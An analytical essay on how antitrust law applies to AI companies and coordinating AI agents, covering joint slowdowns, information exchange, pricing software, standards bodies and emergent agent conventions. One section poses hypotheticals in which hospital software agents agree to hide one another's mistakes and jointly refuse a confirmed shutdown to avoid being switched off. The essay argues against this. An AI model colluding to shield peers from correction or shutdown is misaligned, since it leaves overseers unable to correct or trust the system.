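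Antitrust lawyers disagree about whether a joint slowdown would be legal. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and count as ancillary restraints, according to the French technology site Clubic. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the same division, warns of *quality manipulation*, in which competitors agree not to improve their products. His example is a pact to hold back safety measures, which would closely resemble the car makers' agreement. The subscribers make a similar complaint about a pact to hold back capabilities. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies have chosen their words badly and could have proposed joint safety protocols that led to slower releases.

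Lawrence's argument works only for some pacts. If the companies build a shared test for dangerous capabilities and promise not to release a model that fails it, the promise supports a separate project. A bare agreement to train more slowly supports no such project, and the claim that competition in speed endangers the public is very close to the argument the engineers lost in *Professional Engineers*. One expert polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thinks that decision arguably prevents judges from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Bergmayer's advice could help the companies, but only if the protocols are real, because Taft's test depends on an agreement's main purpose, not its wording.

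Congress was already considering an exemption before Amodei wrote his essay. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) proposed one in June for the annual defence bill, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow version. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), a separate bill introduced in July, would cover both conversations between companies and agreements to delay or limit the training and release of AI.

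No exemption appears to have become law by the end of November. On November 30, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for stricter rules and pointed to pauses that each company had made on its own (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Section 1 does not prevent a company from pausing alone.

### Pretexts and disasters

One side in this dispute fears that the law will allow harmful cooperation, while the other fears that it will deter useful cooperation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that uncertainty about antitrust already deters useful cooperation on security, and that official opinions often take months when companies need an answer quickly.

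A simple calculation shows why it is hard to avoid both mistakes. Let $q$ be the chance that a coalition's safety claim is genuine, $D$ the damage that a genuine restraint would prevent after subtracting its costs, and $H$ the harm done if the claim is a pretext. Allowing the restraint does more good than harm on average if

$$qD > (1-q)H, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q > \frac{H}{H+D}.$$

When $D$ and $H$ are equal, the claim has to be more likely genuine than not. When $D$ is 99 times $H$, a 1% chance that it is genuine is enough. A coalition could therefore get almost anything approved by describing a large enough disaster. A judge who ignores every such claim cannot be fooled, but will also forbid the restraint when the disaster is real. It makes more sense to have someone outside the coalition check whether the claim is genuine and how large the danger is. The decided cases and the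 proposed laws suggest four filters for this.

The first filter is a *public mandate*. The Dutch bar had legal authority to regulate lawyers, but the designers in *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941) had no such authority over shops. They boycotted shops that sold copies of their dresses and ran their own tribunals to decide which shops had sold them. The Supreme Court held that they could not take over the government's job, even if the copying was illegal. A mandate is weaker protection when its recipients helped write it, which is Ferguson's worry about AI companies.

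People harmed by the restraint should also be able to *challenge* it, so they need to know it exists. The bill by Schiff and Banks does badly on this point because companies would have to notify the Justice Department before putting a joint delay into effect, but the department would have to keep the notice from the public. Some secrecy is sensible because a description of a model's weakness could help an attacker, but the department could still publish which companies had agreed to wait and for how long.

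*Narrow scope* leaves companies less to gain from a pretext. Under the bill, a notice must name a specific risk and describe the proposed restriction, and no more than an "insubstantial part" of the conduct may serve another purpose. But the bill sets no time limit. Its statement that it does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts applies only to the exchange of information and assistance, not to agreements on delay. The companies would still have to prove that an agreement on delay was exclusively for security, so a price cartel should fail that test, but there is no obvious reason to exclude these agreements from the statement.

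Independent verification probably matters most, because it tests whether the claim behind a restriction is true. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes a draft law from Anthropic under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine models. They would report certain grave dangers within 72 hours, and a federal judge would decide whether to stop a release. A company could pay its evaluators as long as this did not affect their independence, which may be hard to ensure. The draft does not cover joint slowdowns. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying the company was still working out whether and how to turn the ideas on pacing into policy.

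Verification also has to cover an agreement's effects on both safety and customers. Latta's June proposal would end companies' exemption if the Justice Department or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. The July bill removed the FTC's role. It would instead let a court stop an agreement if the companies could not prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that the agreement was likely to increase security risks overall. The July version is a better test of a safety claim because a sincere pause could still be dangerous if less careful developers used it to get ahead. But the bill would give the court no way to stop a sincere pause that reduces risk slightly and harms customers a great deal.

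### Agents that refuse and agents that shield each other

The clinic's booking agents could argue that their rota improves safety because fewer double bookings mean fewer rushed appointments. An American judge could count better appointments as an ordinary benefit to patients. Under the filters, the agents would need the administrator's approval, and a doctor who works for neither side would have to check whether appointments had become safer. The other 400 patients would also have to know about the rota and be able to object.

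A joint refusal can be easier to justify. Suppose someone splits the design of a toxin among five agents that work for different companies, so that no single request looks dangerous. The agents compare the requests, see the pattern and all refuse. Without the comparison, none would have known to refuse its own request. The refusal passes the filters if the law or the companies' own instructions forbid such work, the agents refuse only these five requests, they tell the customer and a person at each company, and an outside specialist can review the decision. A researcher with a legitimate reason could then get the refusal reversed. If the agents instead refused all future work from that customer and told nobody, they would be acting much like the dress designers.

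Suppose that several agents maintain a hospital's software and agree not to report one another's mistakes. They say that a report might lead the hospital to switch one of them off, which would endanger patients. They may be right about the danger, but nobody gave them this task, secrecy keeps anyone from challenging the agreement, the promise covers every mistake, and the agents control the evidence that could test their claim. An obvious less restrictive alternative is to tell the hospital about both the mistake and the danger so that staff can arrange a safe handover. Under the definition Schiff and Banks use, AI that substantially reduces its operator's ability to oversee or disable it is itself a security risk.

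An overseer could reasonably adopt a bright-line rule that no safety purpose justifies an agreement among agents to make one another harder to correct. Agents could still refuse harmful work under this rule. When they refuse to design a toxin, for example, people can still question them, change their instructions or switch them off.

The rule has to consider effects, because agents can shield one another by refusing a task. If the hospital asks one agent to help shut down another, and all of them agree to refuse because they say the shutdown would harm patients, their refusal of a task they call harmful also makes correction harder. They may warn the hospital and ask a person to confirm the order, but once someone with the authority to confirm it does so, they should not jointly obstruct it.

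## Judge what agents may tell one another

Agents have to compare the requests they received before they can refuse a dangerous job together, but they also have to share information to cover for one another. Competition authorities often have to judge an exchange of information by itself, because they can prove that rivals made the exchange but not that they agreed on anything else.

The same exchange of information can improve decisions or hold a cartel together. A sawmill that knows how much timber other mills have in stock can avoid cutting boards that nobody will buy. It can also use the figures to check whether the others are limiting production as they promised. Members of a cartel have to agree on terms, notice when somebody breaks them and punish whoever does. Lawyers call an exchange that helps with any of these tasks a *facilitating practice*, because it makes collusion easier without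 itself fixing a price.

A simple example shows why the age of the information matters. Suppose two sellers each earn 50 a month while both keep prices high, and 10 a month when they compete. A seller that secretly undercuts the other earns 90 a month until the other finds out, and then both go back to competing. Each seller values next month's profit at $\delta = 0.9$ of the same profit today, because the market may change. If discovery takes $k$ months, cheating does not pay as long as

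$$90(1-\delta^k) + 10\delta^k \leq 50, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta^k \geq 0.5.$$

Since $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ and $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$, the sellers can keep prices high if they discover cheating within six months, but not if they take seven. Sales reports published seven months late would be useless for policing this cartel, although they could still help a newcomer decide whether to build a factory.

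### From sawmills to salaries

In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), 365 hardwood producers reported their sales to a trade association, which sent the details to all of them each week. They also estimated their future production and met to discuss the market. The association's manager warned them against producing too much, and prices rose steeply. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the scheme was unlawful, although the government had no proof of an explicit agreement on price or output. Justice Brandeis dissented because he thought small, scattered mills needed such information to compete sensibly.

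Four years later, in *Maple Flooring* (1925), the Court allowed 22 flooring makers to exchange information. They made about 70% of the country's flooring of their kinds, whereas the hardwood producers had made only about a third of its hardwood. But the flooring makers' association circulated average costs and figures on past sales, did not name customers, and published its statistics in trade journals that buyers could read. Chief Justice Taft dissented because he saw no real difference between the two cases.

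In *Container Corp.* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. A company that answered expected the same in return. The companies had no trade association and exchanged no regular reports, but they held about 90% of the market in the southeastern United States. Prices were falling and new firms kept entering, but the Court inferred that prices would have fallen further without the exchange.

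The plasterboard makers in *Gypsum* (1978) phoned one another to check whether a rival had really offered a customer a discount. They said they needed to check because a law against price discrimination allowed discounts that matched a rival's offer. The Court rejected this excuse because such calls also help a cartel detect members who cheat. But it held that exchanging prices is not illegal per se, and that the effects of an exchange depend mostly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

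An exchange of information can also break the law without any agreement to fix prices, if a court finds under the rule of reason that it harms competition. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee accused fourteen oil companies of using detailed salary surveys to hold down pay. An appeals court let the case go ahead, objecting that the data were current and specific, that the companies discussed them at meetings, and that employees could not see them.

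European courts are stricter when companies share their plans. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), five Dutch mobile operators met once and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The Court of Justice held that one meeting can be enough for a restriction by object if it removes uncertainty about what rivals will do and when. Courts also presume that a company uses what it has learned if it stays in the market. In *Banco BPN* (2024), fourteen Portuguese banks had spent over a decade exchanging their lending volumes and the interest margins they intended to charge. The Court held that exchanging intended margins can be a restriction by object even if it isn't part of a wider cartel.

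| Factor | Lowers suspicion | Raises suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Too old to affect current decisions | Current or continuously updated, as in *Todd* |
| Aggregation | Averages, as in *Maple Flooring* | Individual sales, as in *American Column* |
| Identifiability | Nobody can tell whose figure it is | A price for a named customer, as in *Container* |
| Past or future | Completed sales | Planned changes, as in *T-Mobile* |
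| Public access | Buyers or workers see it too | Only the rivals see it |
| Concentration | Many small firms | A few firms with most of the market, as in *Gypsum* |

These factors have no fixed weights. Concentration counted against the flooring makers more than against the hardwood producers, yet the flooring makers won because their information was less useful to a cartel. Information can also help competitors collude even when it is public. In the early 1990s, U.S. airlines posted future fares in a shared computer system that travel agents could read. The Justice Department alleged that the airlines were using these fares to negotiate with one another, and the airlines settled.

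American agencies once turned several of the factors into a safe harbour. Under policy statements for health care, which businesses in other industries also followed, the agencies would normally not challenge a survey of prices or wages if:

- a third party ran it,
- the data were more than three months old,
- at least five providers contributed to each statistic,
- no provider accounted for more than 25% of it, and
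- nobody could tell what a particular provider charged or paid.

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. A senior department official, Doha Mekki, explained that machine learning can make old data valuable again.

### Pricing software that pools data

Software can use rivals' data without showing it to anyone. Two American appeals courts have considered cases about hotels that used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn, and reached opposite results.

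Judge Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, upheld the dismissal of a suit by guests of Las Vegas hotels. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another, and they did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. That left only each hotel's separate licence for Cendyn's software, and Bea thought these licences did not stop the hotels from competing. He compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late. Each hotel may then charge for a late check-out, but it still wants to win guests from the others. In a footnote, he said the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information.

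Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels did allege pooling. According to their complaint, each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its current prices and occupancy, and Cendyn's software combined the hotels' data to recommend room rates. The hotels could override a recommendation, but Cendyn allegedly scored them on how often they did. Between 2017 and 2019, their occupancy fell 8% while their room revenue rose about 22%. This was odd for casinos, which normally want full rooms because guests gamble. In July 2026, the Third Circuit reinstated the suit in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026).

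The court treated the alleged exchange as a facilitating practice that helped support an inference of price fixing. The exchange counted even if no hotel saw another's data, because the recommendations gave each hotel the benefit of it. But the court was judging only the complaint and made no finding about how the software works. It also cited research by Miklós-Thal and Tucker, who found that better forecasts can tempt a seller to undercut its rivals when it expects high demand. Pooling data therefore does not always make collusion easier.

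Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two rulings. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that a claim of agreement among competitors can survive if they pooled sensitive data. Holland & Knight's reading fits better, because both complaints said that users accepted about 90% of Cendyn's recommendations, but only the Atlantic City guests alleged pooling and still claimed that the hotels had agreed. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) goes too far in saying that no antitrust theory works if the software uses each client's data separately, because hotels could still agree among themselves to follow the software's recommendations, which Bea wrote would undoubtedly break the law.

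The settlement with RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords, sets more exact limits. A federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case against it was still active at the time, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

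The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes a settlement that sets different rules for running and training software that recommends rents. When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only public data and the landlord's own. In training, it may also learn from other landlords' private data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease. The settlement treats a lease as inactive once its data are 16 months old, because only about 7% of American leases run for more than a year. New models trained on private data may not distinguish one part of the country from another. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and the department may inspect the code.

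The department says the right limits depend on the industry, so these periods would not necessarily suit hotels, let alone AI agents. One commentator told Bisnow that the deal is "a green light for a lot of collaboration through an intermediary". Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, quoted by Common Dreams, objects that landlords can also fix prices with public data, and they can if they agree to follow the same recommendations. In a July filing in the same case, the Justice Department (2026) said that data can still be public even if people have to pay for them. A landlord may find a subscription worthwhile when hardly any tenant would, so the tenants may be no better informed than the oil companies' employees in *Todd*.

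### Warnings and intentions

Companies under cyberattack also need to share information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This information includes the address of a malicious server or a pattern that identifies a harmful file, but not prices, output or business plans. Mondaq suggests that AI companies could share model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques on similar terms. The agencies' statement can guide courts, but it does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

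A warning about a hazard differs from a statement of intent because the recipient can use it without knowing what the sender will do. If one agent warns another that a server is sending forged payment confirmations, the second can check the server and decide for itself how to respond. If the first agent instead says that it won't bid below £50 tomorrow, it gives the second a reason not to bid below £50 either, and a way to check later whether the first kept its word.

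A colluder can phrase an invitation to collude as a warning. The hardwood association's manager warned of overproduction, and the Atlantic City complaint quotes a former Cendyn executive who urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". Both were warning against competition. An overseer should therefore ask whether the danger would exist even if the other agents kept making their own decisions well. A compromised server would still be dangerous, whereas falling prices are what those decisions are supposed to produce.

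Some statements of intent are harmless or even necessary. An agent about to restart a database should tell the other agents that use it, and nobody relies on those agents to choose their restart times independently. At the clinic, an agent that announces it will take Tuesday's ten o'clock slot helps prevent a double booking. If it tells only the other eleven agents, the 400 patients outside the rota may still waste time trying to book that slot. A calendar everyone can read would avoid this.

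### What the factors mean for agents

AI agents can exchange much more than prices. What they share may have a good use and still help them to collude.

| What agents share | A good use | How it could help collusion | A safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Tracing a fault | Showing who broke a pact | Only the entries about the fault, after a delay |
| Memory | Not repeating mistakes | Passing a pact on to new agents | Facts about the task, without notes on rivals' behaviour |
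| Plans | Avoiding duplicate work | Settling the terms of a pact | Where everyone affected can see them |
| Instructions | Checking what another agent may do | Revealing the most its principal would pay | Only the parts about authority and safety |
| Source code | Finding bugs | Making promises that depend on the other's code | To an overseer, who answers specific questions |

Concentration still matters, because a thousand agents can safely share plans that would let twelve agents divide up a clinic. The agents' speed also matters. In the example with two sellers, discovery had to come within six months because each round of the market lasted a month. If two agents meet every minute, and each values the next round at 0.999 of the present one, discovery has to come within 692 rounds, or less than twelve hours. A day-old log may therefore be too late for policing.

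Shared memory is harder to judge because agents can coordinate through it without sending one another messages. Steptoe, a law firm, describes a marketing tool that analyzes several competitors' confidential results, finds that they earn less when they pursue the same customers, and steers each company toward different ones. A shared memory could have the same effect if it recorded which agents usually get what they want and advised the others to seek something else. An overseer should therefore examine the advice agents receive from a shared memory as well as the entries in it.

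Agents that exchange many messages, as on the unsanctioned board in the July 2026 attack, may mix technical facts with plans. A rule that classifies whole channels as technical or strategic would then misclassify some messages, so the overseer would have to sort them individually.

### Agents that can read one another's code

Reading another agent's code can replace all three things a cartel needs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose the two sellers from the earlier example meet only once. If one sets a high price and the other a low one, the high-priced seller earns 0 and the low-priced seller earns 90. Each submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, charge the high price. Otherwise, charge the low price."

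Both sellers then charge the high price and earn 50. A seller that submits a different program faces a low price, so it earns at most 10. Neither can gain by changing its program, even though they will never meet again. The code contains the terms of the deal, and the low price punishes cheating. Neither seller needs to watch what the other charges, because comparing the two programs detects cheating.

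The same method can support useful promises. Two agents that test software could each promise to reveal their failures if the other does, and two that share a computer cluster could each promise to give up some capacity if the other does. Without such a commitment, agents that meet only once might each hold back for fear that the other would take advantage. But agents that read each other's code can make harmful promises as well as useful ones, since the two sellers can use this method to sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least the 10 it would earn from competition.

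This is harder in practice for agents built on language models. Their behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and any tools they can use, so an agent that reads only another's prompt can't be sure how the other will act. It also needs proof that the other is running what it disclosed. Requiring identical programs is fragile, because a single changed comma would end the cooperation. Agents may still be able to cooperate using a less exact check, such as testing how the other responds in a few important situations.

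It makes sense to let an overseer read everything and to be much more careful about what competing agents can read. Harrington's proposal to inspect pricing algorithms would likewise show the code to an investigator, not to a rival. If one agent needs to know whether another is safe to work with, the overseer can check and answer yes or no. Agents could still make conditional commitments with the overseer's approval, as long as the overseer can see the condition and the people it affects can object.

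### Can an agent work out what was removed?

Ageing and aggregating data protects outsiders only if competing agents cannot reconstruct the details removed. This problem predates AI agents. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* recounts the allegation that Agri Stats, which circulated data among American meat producers, had only "loosely anonymized" its reports. Loose anonymization would make it easier for a producer to recognise its competitors.

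An exchange can also satisfy every number in the old safe harbour and still reveal an individual figure. Suppose a third party publishes two reports about the same week, both four months later. One covers six booking agents, which had an average of 12 cancellations each. The other leaves out one agent and gives an average of 11.6 for the remaining five. The missing agent must have had

$$6 \times 12 - 5 \times 11.6 = 14$$

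cancellations. Each report has at least five contributors, and none of them need account for more than 25% of the total. The leak comes from the combination, so the third party has to check each new report against everything it has already released.

Adding random errors to the figures would help, unless agents can ask for the same figure repeatedly and get a new error each time. If each error has a standard deviation of 10, averaging 100 answers reduces it to 1. The third party should give the same altered figure every time or limit the number of questions.

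The age of shared information may be even less of a safeguard with agents. A company's pricing plans change as managers and costs change, but an agent that keeps the same model and prompt may respond to a situation this year much as it did last year. A year-old log could therefore be too old for policing a pact but still very useful for predicting what the agent will do tomorrow. An agent's logs should count as old only once its model or instructions have changed enough to alter its behaviour. Even then, they may reveal goals that its principal still holds.

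To test whether shared logs are anonymous, an overseer could remove the names from 100 excerpts of the twelve booking agents' logs and ask a separate agent who wrote each one. Random guessing would get about eight right. If the separate agent gets 60 right, removing the names has not made the logs anonymous. To test whether shared data reveals other information, such as a planned price, the overseer should compare the separate agent's predictions with and without that data, because an agent may be able to work out a price from public facts alone. The separate agent should also have whatever the coalition's members already know, since a member can subtract its own figure from a total to get the others' combined figure.

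Passing the test shows only that the tested agent could not recover the information. A better model might succeed next year with the same data, and the overseer cannot take back what agents have already copied. It is safer not to give competing agents, in any form, details that would stay useful for years, such as the most a principal is willing to pay.

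## Judge shared protocols and joint research

Agents can share logs or warnings only in a format they can all read. Such a format is a *standard*, a common set of technical or quality requirements. Rivals who write a standard together choose a design that customers would otherwise have chosen through their purchases, but competition law still mostly favors standards. For example, phones from different makers can call each other only because they follow the same rules, and the makers still compete on price and quality.

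The people who know enough to write a good standard usually work for companies that will profit from it. They can therefore use the standard against a competitor, and three American cases show how.

### Capturing the test, the interpretation or the vote

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas suppliers and rival makers, tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. According to the complaint in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1961), rivals influenced the tests and the Association refused its seal. Two gas companies then refused to supply gas for the burner, so their customers could not use it. The Court held only that the lower courts should not have dismissed the suit, so it did not decide whether the tests were biased.

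*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) concerned the interpretation of a standard. The Society's boiler code, which 46 states had adopted, required boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated sales of these devices. In 1971 Hydrolevel, whose device worked after a short delay, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a letter asking whether a device with a delay complied. McDonnell & Miller sent the letter to the Society, which passed it to the same chairman to answer. He warned that the water might fall too low during the delay, although fitting the device higher on the boiler would have solved that problem. A member of staff signed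 the answer without checking it, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

The Supreme Court held the Society liable by six votes to three, after Hydrolevel had sold its assets for salvage value, keeping only the lawsuit. Justice Blackmun said such organisations could be "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity". He reasoned that if the Society were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible. Justice Powell objected that the Society answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about this code alone, and that one dishonest answer could now cripple it. Blackmun's argument seems stronger, because only the Society could have stopped an official from answering his own question.

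In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a fire-safety association was voting on whether its electrical code should allow plastic tubing for wires as well as steel. Allied, the largest maker of steel tubing, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied alone recruited 155, including a sales director's wife. The companies paid over $100,000 in expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies to tell the recruits when and how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, so it would have passed easily without the recruits' votes.

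Allied argued that it had followed the association's rules. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because a standards body also needs safeguards against bias by members with a financial interest. The safety question was real, since burning plastic might give off toxic fumes, but none of the recruits spoke about it.

### The European conditions for a standard

European law tries to prevent capture by setting conditions for the procedure. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* explains that a standard normally does not restrict competition under Article 101(1) if:

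- participation is unrestricted,
- the procedure is transparent,
- nobody has to comply with the standard, and
- everyone can have access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, known as *FRAND* terms.

A standard that fails one of these conditions can still be lawful. The Commission then examines its effects, and the parties can claim an exemption under Article 101(3). The 2023 guidelines also allow more flexibility to restrict participation, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new horizontal guidelines*. That flexibility makes sense for technical work that a very large committee might never finish.

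A transparent procedure would probably have exposed the scheme against Hydrolevel, because other people would have seen who wrote both the question and the answer. The steel companies succeeded against the makers of plastic tubing because it was easy to join the association and vote, so open participation would not have prevented that. A standards body therefore also needs to balance the interests of its voters, for example by limiting how many votes one industry can cast.

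The condition that compliance be voluntary can also mean little in practice. The Society's boiler code was only advisory until a state made it law. Even without a law, customers may refuse to buy anything that doesn't meet a standard. A judge should therefore look at what happens to companies that ignore a standard as well as what its rules require.

### What fair access prevents

A company that owns a patent needed for a standard can charge much more after the standard is set. Suppose phone makers can choose between a free way to save battery power and a patented one worth €2 more per phone. Before they choose, the patent owner cannot charge more than €2, because the makers would use the free method. If they choose the patented method and design their phones around it, and switching would then cost €12 per phone, the owner can charge up to €14.

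Economists call this *patent hold-up*. On 10 million phones, the extra €12 comes to €120 million, which rewards the owner for the makers' dependence rather than for the invention. A FRAND promise made before the choice should keep the royalty close to €2, but standards bodies rarely define "reasonable", so courts often have to.

A promise also helps only if the committee knows about the patent. Dell twice certified that it had no patent covering a proposed standard, and later demanded royalties from companies that used the standard. In a 1996 settlement with the FTC, it agreed not to enforce its patent against them.

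Many standards need patents from several owners. In that case, joint licensing can lower the price. Suppose a product needs two patents and has no other costs, and buyers take $100 - P$ units at price $P$. If the owners set their royalties $r_1$ and $r_2$ separately, each maximises

$$r_i(100-r_1-r_2), \quad \text{which gives} \quad r_1=r_2=33\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The total price is about 67, and buyers take 33 units. If the owners instead license both patents together in a *patent pool*, their most profitable price is 50 and buyers take 50 units. Buyers pay less, and the owners earn 2,500 instead of about 2,222. If the patents were alternatives to each other, competition would push the price toward zero, and a pool would raise it to 50.

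ICLE therefore wants American agencies to presume that pools of complementary patents are lawful if the pools license on FRAND terms and the owners can also license separately. It opposes similar treatment for manufacturers that negotiate royalties as a group, because such groups resemble a buyers' cartel. That objection is weaker before a standard is chosen, when joint negotiations can make patent owners compete to have their technology included. In 2007 the American agencies said they would generally judge such negotiations under the rule of reason.

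### Why joint research gets lenient treatment

Sharing costs can correct the underinvestment in research that ICLE describes. Suppose a project costs 60 and is worth 50 to each of two companies, whichever of them pays for it. Neither will do it alone, because the company that paid would lose 10. If they split the cost equally, each pays 30 and has a net gain of 20.

Joint research can also slow progress. In 1969 the American government accused the largest car makers of using a joint programme on exhaust controls to keep any of them from introducing better controls before the others. The makers settled without admitting it. If they had competed, each would have had a reason to be first.

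In 1984 Congress passed what is now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to encourage useful joint projects. The act requires courts to judge the joint research it covers under the rule of reason, and since 1993 it has also covered some joint production. Partners can notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement. If they later lose a lawsuit over conduct they described in the notice, they pay only the actual damages instead of the usual three times that amount. The government publishes the partners' names and a description of the project.

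In 2004 Congress extended the Act to standards bodies that have open and balanced procedures, allow appeals and decide by consensus. The extension protects the body but not the companies that take part. Under this rule, the engineers' Society might have owed Hydrolevel single damages, while McDonnell & Miller could still have owed triple damages.

The Act does not protect partners who divide markets or share price and cost information that the research doesn't require. It also generally doesn't protect promises not to do other research, unless the partners need those promises to keep information confidential. Similarly, partners lose the European exemption for research agreements if they agree not to do independent research in an unrelated field, or in the same field after their project ends.

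The American Antitrust Institute doubts that companies need extra protection, because the agencies have brought few civil cases against collaborations and rivals harmed by an efficient project usually cannot sue. ICLE replies that the harm comes from projects that never start. It cites a report suggesting that antitrust concerns may have discouraged OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's unreleased models in 2025. This evidence is weak because the companies also had commercial reasons to keep those models from a rival. The American notification system partly addresses both concerns by making research less risky for the partners and easier for others to watch.

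When AI agents from different companies do research together, they also learn about their companies' competitors. For joint projects between companies, the European Commission recommends a *clean team*, a small group of employees who handle sensitive information but take no part in commercial decisions. A company could similarly assign the joint project to a separate AI agent that cannot see or set the company's prices. It could also delete that agent's memory when the project ends, which it can't do with an employee. An overseer would still have to check the results the agent passes on, because they could contain a competitor's plans.

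### Who governs agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for an agent to use outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a database. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Anthropic launched MCP in 2024. In December 2025 it gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation six months earlier.

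| European condition | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Open participation | Anyone can propose changes, but the lead maintainers have a veto | Anyone can contribute, but representatives of large technology companies held the first seats on the steering committee |
| Transparent procedure | Proposals and technical discussions are public | Proposals and technical discussions are public |
| No duty to adopt | The rules impose none | The rules impose none |
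| FRAND access | Free open-source licence | Free open-source licence |

Both protocols largely meet the last three conditions on paper. Suggesting a change is open to more people than deciding on one. MCP gives its technical posts to individuals and reserves none for companies. But a maintainer whose employer sells AI agents still has a conflict of interest, so a maintainer should not decide alone on a question that affects a competitor.

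A free licence doesn't completely prevent hold-up either. A2A uses the Apache 2.0 licence, and MCP has been moving to it from an older licence that doesn't mention patents. Apache 2.0 covers patents that contributors own and that their own contributions would infringe, so a company that contributes nothing could still own a patent essential to the protocol.

The same abuses can happen in new ways with agent protocols. A directory of approved tools can work like the gas association's seal, because agents may refuse to use anything that isn't listed. Packing a vote is also much cheaper with agents. The steel companies spent at least $430 on each of their recruits, but one person can create thousands of agent accounts for very little. A standards body could let any agent submit technical comments, but it should count votes per person or organisation behind the agents.

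Governments have also started to work on agent standards. In February 2026 the American standards agency, NIST, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. Its early work included a request for comments on how to secure agents and a paper on how to identify them and control what they may do. NIST generally cannot make companies follow its standards, so the initiative does not require them to adopt any protocol. A government department could still do so indirectly by buying only agents that use a particular protocol.

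At the clinic, a public format for announcing free slots could meet all four conditions. The rota fails the condition on participation because only twelve agents belong to it. Opening it to other agents would not help patients who have no agent, so the clinic would also have to let patients join through its staff. Fair terms would give each member turns in proportion to the number of patients it represents. A single patient who joined the 600 already represented would get one turn in 601.

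### Conventions that nobody drafted

Agents can also develop a shared convention without a committee or a written rule. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; journal version 2025). In the main experiment, 24 agents all ran on the same language model. The experimenters repeatedly picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

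Ashery and colleagues ran the game with three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In every case the whole population settled on one letter. The three more advanced models did so within about 15 rounds of play across the population. Groups of up to 200 agents and groups that chose from 26 letters also reached agreement.

In games with two letters, agents showed no clear preference in their first round, but populations still settled on one letter more often than the other. With the letters M and Q, for example, agents with a particular history of two failed rounds chose M 85% of the time. When the experimenters swapped the letters in that history, agents chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this spread as agents copied choices that had worked. An overseer who tested each agent separately, before it had any history, would have missed the bias.

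The experimenters then took populations that had long agreed on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. Once this committed minority was large enough, everyone else switched to its letter. A smaller minority left the group divided. The number needed varied widely between models and was higher when the population tended to favour the established letter. Earlier experiments with people had found a tipping point of about 25%.

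These experiments show that a population of agents can settle on a rule, and that a few agents can sometimes change it, without any procedure that a lawyer could identify. But the experiments involved arbitrary letters and a direct reward for matching, so they do not measure how often deployed agents will develop harmful conventions.

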